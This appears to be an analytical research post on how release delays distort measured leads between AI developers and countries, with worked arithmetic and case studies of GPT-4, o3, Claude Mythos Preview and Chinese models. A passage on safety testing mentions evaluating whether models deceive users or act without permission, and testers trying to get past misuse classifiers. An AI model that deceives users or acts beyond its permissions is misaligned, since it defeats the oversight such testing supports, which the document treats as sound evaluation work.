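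OpenAI was still ahead after the correction. To have been level, DeepSeek would have had to hold V4 Pro for eight and a half months longer than OpenAI held GPT-5. Holding periods also can't explain why DeepSeek's own tests implied a lag of only about two months. Applying the same assumed ranges to that figure gives a true lead of one to six months, which doesn't overlap with the range of 7.5 to 12.5 months.

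Holding periods matter much more when the measured lead is short. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and that Sol had come out seven days earlier. The essay rejects this as evidence that the models were equal overall, because 24 of the 35 tests cover images or agent tasks and none covers cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. But anyone who treated the models as equal would measure a one-week lead for OpenAI. With the same assumed holding periods, OpenAI could have been more than four months ahead or about three weeks behind, so the release dates would not establish which company reached that level first.

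### Delaying a release and delaying training

When a developer holds back a finished model, this does not change when it reached that capability, so its true lead stays the same. If it delays training instead, it reaches the capability later and its true lead shrinks. In both cases the model comes out later, and the measured lead falls by the same amount.

Suppose a leader is eight months ahead and both developers normally release their models as soon as they finish them. If the leader finishes its next model on time but holds it for six weeks, the measured lead falls to about six and a half months while the true lead remains eight. If the leader finishes the model six weeks late and releases it immediately, both leads fall to about six and a half months.

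Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was delaying training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls the delay very substantial when American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead.

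The true lead may shrink by less than that, because a late start to pretraining does not have to delay everything that follows. One reader of the post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time post-training them, as part of its normal cycle. If so, those models could reach their final capability on schedule or even early. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which research continues during the six weeks and the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland considers that figure a slight underestimate.

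The follower may also slow down when the leader does. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) attribute part of Chinese developers' progress to American technology. They argue that anyone considering a slowdown should therefore ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed, which today's lag in months does not show.

A third kind of delay is in the developer's own use of a finished model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop later ones. The wait need not affect the public release, so the model's holding period could stay the same. But it slows work on later models, so the leader reaches their capabilities later than it otherwise would.

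*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait applies to each new generation of models. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

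These forecasts concern systems that do not exist yet, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. Still, they point to an assumption behind the claim that a release hold does not change the true lead, which is that the developer's researchers can use the finished model while the public waits. If they cannot, the hold also delays the developer's next models, and part of the fall in its measured lead reflects a real loss.

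## When equal holding periods cancel out and when they do not

One objection to correcting for holding periods is that every developer tests its models and prepares a launch, so every release date is late. If the dates are all late by about the same amount, the gaps between them are still correct. scaling01 relied on something like this argument when dating Mythos Preview by its announcement.

The objection is correct for a lead measured in months when the two holding periods are equal, because the error is the difference between them. Suppose Alder reaches some level of capability on 1 January, Birch reaches it on 1 July, and each holds its model for three months. They release on 1 April and 1 October, so the measured lead is six months, the same as the true lead. The result would be the same if each held its model for a year. As in the formula, the periods have to be equal for equally capable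 models, so holding periods that change over time may not cancel.

Holding periods will rarely match exactly, but chance differences mostly average out in a large sample. Suppose both developers' holding periods vary around the same average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 months. For a single pair of models, the error in the lead has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 months. Averaging over n independent pairs divides that standard deviation by √n, so with 16 pairs it falls to about two weeks. One unusually long hold can therefore distort a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5 alone much more than a trend line through many models.

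Averaging cancels differences in holding periods only if the pairs are independent. Several of the gaps in *How far behind are open models* come from the same two models, o1-preview and R1. If OpenAI held o1-preview unusually long, all of those gaps are too short by the same amount. Averaging also doesn't remove a consistent difference between developers. If one developer always waits two months longer than the other before release, the average of 100 pairs will still be two months off.

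Equal holding periods also preserve a score gap if both developers improve at the same steady rate. At 14 ECI points a year, a three-month hold conceals about 3.5 points of progress at each company, so the gap stays the same. But the rates may differ. scaling01 estimates 18.1 points a year for Anthropic, excluding Mythos Preview, and 13.8 for Moonshot. At those rates, a three-month hold would conceal about 4.5 points at Anthropic and 3.5 at Moonshot, making the public gap about one point too small.

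### Score gaps while progress accelerates

The error is much larger on scales where progress speeds up. The best-known such scale is the time horizon, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, pays human experts to attempt software tasks and times them. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes humans. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

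METR found that exponential growth fits the history of time horizons much better than a straight line. scaling01 puts the doubling time at roughly four months. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses different problems and a language model's guesses at how long people would need to solve them, puts it at 4.8 months.

Suppose time horizons double every four months, Alder's true lead is six months, and both companies hold their models for three months before release. If Alder's best public model has a time horizon of 10 hours, Birch's has one of 10 ÷ 2^(6/4), or about 3.5 hours. The internal models are three months further along, which multiplies both figures by 2^(3/4), or 1.68, so Alder's is at 16.8 hours and Birch's is at 5.9. Alder's time horizon is 2.8 times Birch's in both cases, but the gap is 6.5 hours between the public models and 10.9 hours between the internal ones.

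The ratio is enough to work out the lead in months, but anyone who wants to know what work the leader can do that the follower cannot also needs the gap in hours. Judging by the public models, Alder can automate tasks that take a person a little over a working day. Its internal models can actually automate tasks that take two working days, while Birch's still cannot automate tasks that take one. Letting METR test the internal models would not settle the matter, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

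On a benchmark scored in percentages, the public gap can instead overstate the internal gap. Under the one-parameter model that CAISI uses, a leader whose capability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a follower one unit below has a 27% chance. If both internal models are two units better than the public ones, their chances are 88% and 73%. The public gap is 23 percentage points but the internal gap is only 15, because the leader's score is closer to 100% and has less room to rise.

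Even the ECI frontier sped up around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15, according to an earlier analysis by Epoch AI. A leader speeds up before its follower does, so the gap between their internal models starts to widen before the public gap does. If the true lead were six months and both developers held their models for three months before release, the internal gap would have grown from 4 points to almost 6 before the public gap changed.

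### Unequal release intervals

A company that holds each model only briefly before release can still have an old model on the market if it rarely releases new ones. Suppose Alder and Birch both improve their internal models steadily and hold each model for one month before release, but Alder releases every two months and Birch every six. Alder's public model is one month behind its research on release day and three months behind by the next release, for an average of two months. Birch's public model goes from one month behind to seven, for an average of four.

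A researcher who measures the gap every day and averages the results will therefore overstate Alder's lead by two months, reporting eight months if the true lead is six. The daily measurements will range from about five months on the day Birch releases a model to about eleven just before it releases the next. The low point is below six because Alder's first public model to beat Birch's came out, on average, a month later than it would have if Alder released continuously.

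Epoch AI's day-by-day estimate of the gap between open and closed models includes this kind of waiting. Trend lines largely avoid it because they use each model only once, at its release date, when its capability is out of date only by its holding period. scaling01 prefers fitted lines because models seldom have exactly equal scores, and using the nearest match above or below makes the measured lead too short or too long. However, a line fitted to several years of releases can hide a recent change in the trend.

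Release intervals now make little difference to the measured lead between the two leading American companies. Segreto (2026) calculated the average number of days between flagship releases in *The Release Clock*. Anthropic's average fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 and then 35. The 2026 figures run to mid-July. They differ by six days, which would shift the measured lead by about half that, or three days, on average.

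DeepSeek has had longer pauses between releases. In Epoch AI's data, 144 days separate V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, from V4 Pro. DeepSeek's newest model was on average 72 days old during that period, and a daily comparison that used only DeepSeek's models would have added all 72 days to its average lag. If DeepSeek's researchers were making steady progress internally, the measured gap grew partly because of the release schedule, but if they had nothing better than V3.2 until shortly before V4 Pro, the gap really was growing.

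### Models that never come out

The formula does not apply to a model that its developer never releases, but we can still measure how long the developer takes to release one at least as good. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was at least as good at most of what Mythos Preview could do, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview.

The next example shows how much one missing model can change the measured lead. Alder finishes models that score 100, 105 and 110 in months 0, 4 and 8. Birch matches each score six months later, and both companies normally hold a finished model for one month before releasing it. The table gives the month in which each company first offers the public a score of 105 or better.

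| Who never releases the 105 model | Alder | Birch | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 11 | 6 months |
| Alder only | 9 | 11 | 2 months |
| Birch only | 5 | 15 | 10 months |
| Both | 9 | 15 | 6 months |

The error cancels only if both companies skip the same step. That seems unlikely to happen often, because a company's reasons for withholding a model usually depend on its own position. Delaney and Acharya point out that a company with sole access to a model that speeds up research has every reason to guard it, while a follower with a weaker model has less to guard.

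Google's early language models show how large the effect can be. Google Research announced PaLM in April 2022, and Epoch AI lists it as unreleased, with a score of 114.6. OpenAI first passed that level with GPT-3.5, which Epoch scores at 118.6 and dates to 15 March 2022. Google didn't release a model at PaLM's level until PaLM 2-L in May 2023. By release dates, Google reached that level 14 months after OpenAI, although it had announced PaLM within three weeks of GPT-3.5. The scores are rough, and PaLM's uncertainty range is 99 to 119, but no plausible correction would widen the three-week gap to 14 months.

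### Countries and other groups

A country's public frontier reaches a given capability when the first of its companies releases a model that good. If company i finishes its model at time T_i and holds it for h_i, that happens at

min(T_i + h_i)

where the minimum is over all the companies in the country. The first company to release need not be the first to finish.

Suppose Alder finishes its model in month 0 and holds it for six months. Cedar, a rival in the same country, finishes an equally good model in month 2 and holds it for one month. Alder would release in month 6, but Cedar releases in month 3, so the country's public frontier is three months behind its internal frontier. This delay is half of Alder's holding period and three times Cedar's. Outsiders will also think Cedar reached that level first.

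Birch, in another country, finishes a model of the same quality in month 8 and releases it in month 9. The true lead of Alder's country is eight months and the measured lead is six, so the error is two months. Comparing Alder alone with Birch would give a measured lead of three months when the true lead is still eight, an error of five months.

Competition thus limits the error for a country. Even if Alder held its model for two years, its country would still appear to reach that level in month 3, because Cedar's release would show that the country had the capability. The country's delay cannot be longer than the time its second company needs to catch up and release. A single company has no such limit, because a rival's release doesn't reveal what that company has.

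How tight the limit is depends on how close the rivals are. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led the ECI after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. This makes the competition look closer than it was, because OpenAI often overtook its own models. In Epoch AI's later data, OpenAI released ten of the 13 models that have set records since September 2024.

A more useful measure is how long OpenAI's rivals took to match its scores. Google passed GPT-5 after 103 days with Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic passed GPT-5.2 Pro after 126 days with Claude Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.6 had come within a tenth of a point after 56 days. Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5 to itself for a year and Google had not changed its plans, the American public frontier would have reached GPT-5's level about three and a half months late, while OpenAI's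 own measured position would have been off by a year. In 2023, one company's holding period could have delayed the frontier for much longer, because no company passed GPT-4 for 352 days.

A group also releases more often than any of its members. During DeepSeek's 144-day pause, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai together raised the best Chinese score four times. Segreto found that seven American and Chinese companies combined released a flagship model every eight days on average in 2026, while each of the two leaders released one about once a month. Errors from unequal release intervals are therefore smaller for countries than for companies.

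This protection has two limits. First, if something delays all the companies in a country at once, such as a new rule on testing, no rival is free to release early and the whole delay appears in the country's release dates. Second, chance differences in holding periods average out between two companies but not between two groups of different sizes. Suppose holding periods of one, three and five months are equally likely and all the companies in a country finish on the same day. A country with one company waits an average of three months for its first release. With two companies the average wait is 2.1 months, and with four it is 1.4, because a larger group is more likely to include a company that releases quickly. The country with more companies therefore gains a small advantage, even though its companies behave no differently.

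If every company in every country holds its models for exactly the same time before release, the first company to finish is also the first to release, and the measured lead between countries is correct.

### How far behind the public is

Equal holding periods do not distort the measured lead between two developers, but they still delay what the public sees from both. If Alder and Birch each hold their models for three months and Alder's true lead is six months, outsiders measure the lead correctly but first see each new capability three months after Alder has it. If progress continues at the recent pace, Alder's internal model is by then 3.5 ECI points better than its public one and, with task length doubling every four months, can handle tasks 1.7 times as long.

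Longer holds make this worse without changing the measured lead. If both companies waited nine months, outsiders would still correctly put Birch six months behind. But Birch would reach each capability three months before Alder released it. People who took Alder's release as the start of a six-month warning would be too late, since both companies would already have the capability.

For some dangers, the release date is the wrong place to start counting. Delaney and Acharya note that skills that could help with cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons appear first in internal models, and that foreign adversaries may try to steal these models. Anyone who succeeded would have those capabilities without waiting for either company's release.

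The public learns what a model can do later still, because someone has to test it first. METR says its time-horizon evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, and in May 2026 it had no result yet for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. This delay extends the time during which the developer knows more than everyone else, but it does not affect a lead calculated from release dates.

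The table below leaves out the gap in hours and the public's distance from the leader, because even equal holding periods distort them. It assumes steady exponential growth in time horizons, with the same doubling time for both sides.

| Departure from equality | Lead between two companies, in months | Lead between two countries, in months | Ratio of two companies' time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
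| None | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Chance differences in holding periods | Correct on average | Slightly favours the country with more companies | Correct on average |
| Different release intervals | Correct on trend lines, wrong in daily averages | The same, with a smaller error | Wrong on most days |
| One company never releases a model | Wrong at that model's level | Wrong until a rival releases an equal | Wrong until the company releases an equal |
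| One leading company holds its models longer | Wrong by the whole difference | Wrong by no more than the time rivals take to match and release | Wrong |

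## How long developers hold models before release

The error in a published lead depends on how long companies wait to release a finished model, and they seldom say when they finished it. Outsiders usually have to count from some other date near the finish. Counting from a date when the developer was still improving the model, such as the end of pretraining, before post-training, gives the longest the holding period could have been. Counting from a date when the model was already complete, such as when an outside group tested the finished model, gives the shortest it could have been.

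### GPT-4, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

GPT-4 is the best-known case of a long wait before release. Buck counts seven months from the end of pretraining in August 2022 to the release on 14 March 2023, and both dates are reliable. Fortune (2023) described six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use, which is post-training. OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts to test the model in August, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Training and testing therefore overlapped, although people often cite the interval as a case of OpenAI holding back a finished model for safety testing. OpenAI held the finished model for at most seven months, and the version that customers received may have been only weeks old.

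Buck also says that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project known as Q* already existed, to the release of o1-preview in September 2024. The starting date is less certain than the release date, because the research was under way by then but the early models may have been far weaker than o1. At the other extreme, METR received o1-preview for testing on 3 September, nine days before the release.

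These limits are so wide that the true lead is almost unknown. DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months after OpenAI released o1-preview. If DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was ready, the true lead would be 4.6 months if OpenAI had held o1-preview for nine days, and more than 14 months if it had held the model for ten months.

Amodei's "nine to twelve months earlier" means Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained some time between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released the model in June 2024 and a better version, under the same name, in October. The interval between training and release is two to five months if Amodei meant the June version and six to nine if he meant the October one. If the training he dated did not include post-training, these intervals are maximums, like GPT-4's seven months.

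### The two dates of o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI. In the data behind Epoch's May 2026 estimate, the first Chinese model to score higher than o3 is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, with 148.2 to o3's 147.3. OpenAI's lead was therefore 286 days (9.4 months) counting from o3's release, or 403 days (13.2 months) counting from its announcement.

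The longer figure applies Epoch's score to the wrong model. Epoch scored the version OpenAI released in April, which differed from the one it announced in December. If the December version was at least as good, OpenAI had a model that capable at least 117 days before the April release. If it was worse, OpenAI spent some of those 117 days on further training, and the holding period was shorter. METR's tests before the April release took about three weeks, which suggests that something close to the final version existed by late March.

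The choice of date affects the measured lead more here than the matching rule does. Under Epoch's one-point rule for comparing China with the United States, DeepSeek V3.2 had already matched o3 on 1 December 2025. Using V3.2 instead of Kimi K2.5 shortens the lead by about eight weeks, compared with almost 17 weeks for using o3's release date instead of its announcement date.

Epoch also gives two dates for Grok-3 mini, from Elon Musk's company xAI (19 February and 9 April 2025), and for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (5 and 24 September 2025). Release dates can vary by location too. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It notes that these companies have sometimes released models later in the EU and UK than elsewhere, or never released them there.

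A measured lead should be calculated from the first day the public could use, anywhere, the version that earned the score. For o3, that is 16 April. An announcement is still useful evidence about the internal frontier if the developer publishes results for the version it had when it made the announcement.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case. Anthropic gave staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, its first review of this kind. Selected partners got access 42 days later, on 7 April. The public got Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 105 days after internal use began.

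Although Mythos Preview has no complete holding period, we can estimate how long Anthropic kept that level of capability from the public. The test results in the system card come from the final version, so Anthropic had reached that level by 7 April at the latest. If the early version of 24 February had not yet reached it, the public waited between 63 and 105 days for an equivalent model. That model and Mythos Preview have ECI scores only a point apart in scaling01's essay, which supports treating them as roughly equal overall.

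The choice among these dates makes a large difference to the measured lead in cyberattack skills. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, quotes a test by Anthropic's researchers on 100 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview took full control of the program in 6% of trials. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched on 14 August 2026, did so in 4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. The table gives Anthropic's lead in months if 4% is close enough to count as a match, assuming that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after launch, as planned.

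| Anthropic's starting date | To GLM-5.3's launch | To publication of its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use, 24 February | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Restricted release, 7 April | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Fable 5, 9 June | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The lead can thus be anywhere from two to six months. The longest figures start from an internal date and end at a public one, so they wrongly include Z.ai's whole holding period. The shortest figures rely on the June release of Fable 5, which has Mythos-level ability but which customers could not normally use for cybersecurity work. Anthropic gave it filters that detect cybersecurity requests and either block them or pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. There is therefore no general release date that marks when attackers could first get the skill from Anthropic without safeguards.

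### Clues to a completion date

Most models have no equivalent of the 24 February date, so outsiders have to use less direct clues. One is the training-data cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Developers finish a model after collecting its data, so the holding period can't be longer than the time from cutoff to release. It can be much shorter. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff for most of GPT-4's data, 18 months before release, but didn't finish pretraining until August 2022. Developers can also add newer data in post-training, so the published cutoff may not be the date of the latest data.

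Measuring a hold from the end of pretraining can be just as misleading when several models share a base. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training, according to its model page, *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.2 came out on 13 June, so Z.ai must have finished pretraining the base at least 62 days before it launched GLM-5.3. Those 62 days do not measure a hold, because GLM-5.3 did not have its final capability in June. Additional post-training raised the score on Z.ai's own coding benchmark by 50%.

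The dates when outside testers received a model are more useful. miclchen collected them from system cards and METR's reports. An AI model did most of the compiling and miclchen spot-checked its work, so a few entries may be wrong. The list also leaves out models whose developers did not disclose how long outsiders had to test them. The table shows the cases with a clear starting date.

| Model | Outside access or testing began | Public release | Days between |
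|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 |

These intervals understate the holding period if a developer finished a model well before inviting testers, and overstate it if testers received an unfinished version. Apollo Research, a safety testing group, received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, so Anthropic may still have been changing the model ten days before release. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o, outside testers began work about ten weeks before launch but used versions from different stages of training.

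Anthropic's version names contain a second set of dates. In Epoch AI's data, the full name of Claude Opus 4.5 includes the date 1 November 2025, 23 days before its release. The gap is 14 days for Claude Haiku 4.5, eight for Claude Opus 4 and five for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If these are the dates when Anthropic stopped changing the models, the gaps are close to the true holding periods. Opus 4.5 fits that explanation, because the UK's AI Security Institute began testing it 12 days after the date in its name. However, the names of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 contain their release dates, so Anthropic does not seem to follow a single rule. OpenAI generally uses the release date, so its version names can't be used to estimate holding periods.

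Developers sometimes publish results from models that nobody outside the company can use. OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model achieved its gold-medal result in July 2025, and on 28 August Delaney and Acharya wrote that its release was still months away. By then OpenAI had had that mathematical ability for about six weeks. The result doesn't establish a lead in general capability, because a model can excel at competition mathematics and still be worse than GPT-5 at ordinary work. Without the model's scores on other tests, outsiders can't tell which released model is equally capable overall.

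Anthropic's work on lattice cryptography, a form of encryption meant to resist quantum computers, is a more recent case. On 30 November 2026, the company published four papers on results found by an internal Claude model, as The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). The model must have existed before that date, since the research and the write-up took time. To calculate a holding period, an outsider would also need to know when a public model could first have found the same results.

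### Has competition made holds short?

Buck argues that OpenAI could delay releasing GPT-4 because it was far ahead. Its lead has since shrunk, and Buck doubts that it could now hold back a leading model for seven months. The testers' dates are consistent with this. Outsiders got access to or began testing the six models in the table one to four weeks before release, and the dates in Anthropic's version names suggest similar intervals.

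Anthropic's account of Fable 5 also points to pressure to release quickly. Anthropic says it prioritized the strength and coverage of the model's filters over their precision so that it could launch sooner, which meant accepting that the filters would block some harmless requests.

Segreto finds that Anthropic and OpenAI each release a flagship about once a month, but this does not prove that they hold models for less than a month. A company could finish a model every month, hold each for three months and still release one every month.

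Mythos Preview is a harder case for Buck's view. He notes in a footnote that Anthropic published test results about a month after internal use began, although the gap was six weeks according to the dates in the system card. Outsiders therefore learned roughly what the model could do. That matters for Buck's question of how much more an employee knows than an outsider, but it matters less for a lead based on public releases, because customers still had to wait until June for an equivalent model.

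Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Competition puts pressure on a company to sell its model quickly, but that pressure may not be enough when the company thinks a general release would be dangerous. Buck also expects the pressure to weaken if one company pulls well ahead, for example because its own models speed up its research. That company could then keep its best models for internal use with less fear of being overtaken.

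There may have been other long holds in 2026. In July, scaling01 presumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished training GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 but were holding them back because of legal uncertainty over releasing such capable models. By 23 October, Willison compared a new Kimi model with both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on a public ranking. If scaling01 was right, the companies released the models between July and 23 October. But scaling01 was inferring this from outside the companies and did not give a completion date for either model.

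On this evidence, competition has probably shortened the wait for ordinary releases to weeks, but not reliably for the strongest models, whose dates matter most for measuring how far ahead the leader is.

### Do Chinese developers release faster?

The testers' dates do not support Interconnects' guess that Anthropic is the slowest to release its models. Anthropic's intervals in the table are 7, 11 and 12 days, while OpenAI's are 9, 21 and 28. But Anthropic may invite testers later. It described the arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice", and judging by its version names, it may have had Opus 4.5 ready well before testing began.

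DeepSeek V3 is the clearest Chinese case of a quick release. Amodei dated its training to November and December 2024. If training did continue into December, DeepSeek held V3 for less than four weeks, and perhaps only a few days, before releasing it on December 26. Anthropic held the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet much longer, for two to five months, although both figures depend on the description of training given by Amodei, a rival of DeepSeek.

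The evidence for 2026 mostly covers what happens after launch. Chinese developers now often open a new model to customers first and publish the weights later. The table lists examples, mainly from Willison's posts.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Publication of weights | Wait for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | 16 June | 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Planned for two weeks later | 14 days |
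| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Promised by 4 November | Up to 12 days |
| GLM-5.4 | By 23 November | After safety work, with no date given | Unknown |

DeepSeek released the weights for its V4 Flash update at launch on 31 July, but its V4 Pro update in August was at first available only through its service, and the weights came later.

The dates can be uncertain by a day. scaling01 dates the announcement of Kimi K3 to 16 July, while Scientific American dates the launch to 17 July, perhaps because of the time difference between China and the United States. Part of the wait for K3's weights may have been for practical reasons, such as preparing the material released with them. Moonshot published the weights with a technical report, software for running the model efficiently and tools for AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

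Z.ai deliberately delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that they would follow after additional safety evaluation. Z.ai said that the model's cyber skills had developed faster than it expected during post-training. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the two-week delay to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation.

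Axios also describes a tiered programme that gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. If ordinary customers had no access until Z.ai published the weights, the August launch was a restricted release and the holding period lasted at least two weeks. If they could use the model from 14 August, the holding period ended that day, and the two-week wait for the weights matters only when comparing downloadable models.

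Chinese developers can also seem fast because they release previews. Tencent released a preview of its Hy3 model in late April 2026, collected feedback from more than 50 products and did more post-training before releasing the full version in July. DeepSeek also called the April version of V4 Pro a preview. A developer that releases an unfinished model and keeps improving it has little reason to hold the model back for long. Google also released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview, so the practice isn't unique to China.

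It is therefore plausible that Chinese developers release models sooner, but there is little evidence for it. The delay between opening a service and releasing the weights doesn't show how long Moonshot or Z.ai had held the finished model before opening the service. If American companies now release ordinary models within a few weeks of finishing them, Chinese developers can be at most a few weeks faster. The advantage would be larger over the most capable American models, but Z.ai's delays suggest that Chinese developers have also started to hold back the weights of models with strong cyber skills.

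### A range for each group

The evidence supports only rough ranges for how long developers held these models before release. The ranges are wide enough to allow for testers arriving late and for training that continued after they arrived.

| Group | Evidence | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models, 2022 to 2024 | GPT-4, up to 7 months; o1-preview, 9 days to 10 months; Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), up to 5 months | 1 week to 7 months |
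| Ordinary US releases, 2025 and 2026 | Outside access or testing 7 to 28 days before release; some version names dated 5 to 23 days before | 1 week to 2 months |
| US models held back for their abilities | Mythos Preview, 63 to 105 days until a public equivalent; Olympiad model, more than 6 weeks | 2 months or more |
| Chinese models, until first public access | DeepSeek V3, less than 4 weeks; little evidence for later models | 0 to 1 month |
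| Chinese models, from public access until weights | Usually 3 to 14 days; Qwen3.7-Max, never | 0 to 2 weeks, with exceptions |

The two-month upper limit for ordinary US releases is a judgement. It assumes that companies usually invite outsiders to test a model within a month of finishing it. The one-month limit for Chinese models depends heavily on DeepSeek V3 and could easily be too low.

Given these ranges, the correction to an ordinary American model's measured lead over an ordinary Chinese model could be anything from subtracting about three weeks to adding two months. GPT-5's measured lead of 8.5 months over DeepSeek V4 Pro would become a true lead of roughly 7.7 to 10.5 months.

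The correction is larger for a Chinese model that matches Mythos Preview. Measuring the lead from Fable 5's release would leave out the 2 to 3.5 months when Anthropic already had that capability. Even if the Chinese developer had held its own model for a month, the true lead would be 1 to 2.5 months longer than measured.

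## Safety testing and government review as a cause of unequal lags

Developers spend part of the wait before a release checking that the model is safe. If American companies test their finished models for longer than Chinese companies do, by choice or because their government asks them to, the measured American lead will be shorter than the real one.

Testers check whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users or acts without permission. They also try to get past its safeguards, including misuse classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. Outside groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute run their own tests.

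### How much of the testing adds delay

Testing lengthens the holding period only if everything else is ready first. Suppose testing takes t days, of which o days overlap with post-training, and the company needs p days after finishing the model to prepare the launch. If the remaining tests and the launch preparation run side by side, the holding period is

h = max(t − o, p)

Suppose a developer needs 30 days for testing and 14 days to prepare the launch. If it does 20 days of the testing during post-training, the remaining 10 days overlap with launch preparation, and it holds the finished model for 14 days, as it would have with no testing. If all 30 days of testing have to come after post-training, it holds the model for 30 days, and testing accounts for 16 of them.

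The drawback of testing early is that testers see an unfinished model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that companies often tested earlier versions of a model rather than the one they released. It also reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days and that some testers had less than a week with o3. METR had about three weeks, so access must have varied. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. miclchen found clear dates for six later models, and outside testers had no more than 28 days with any of them.

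Shorter outside testing is consistent with shorter holding periods but doesn't prove them, because a company can also save time by moving its own tests into post-training. Classifier work is harder to move, because a company can build a classifier early but has to check it on the final model, which is the one attackers will face. If the classifier isn't good enough, the entire wait for a better one counts toward the holding period, because improving the classifier doesn't change what the model itself can do.

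Closer scrutiny can shorten the delay before release. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators who can follow a model through training should have less testing left to do when it is finished.

### Thirty days for the government

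On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for government access to "covered frontier models" before release. These are models whose cyberattack ability passes a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets with classified tests. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval.

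An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump put off signing that draft in May. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes him as saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and reports that he worried about harming American companies in their competition with China.

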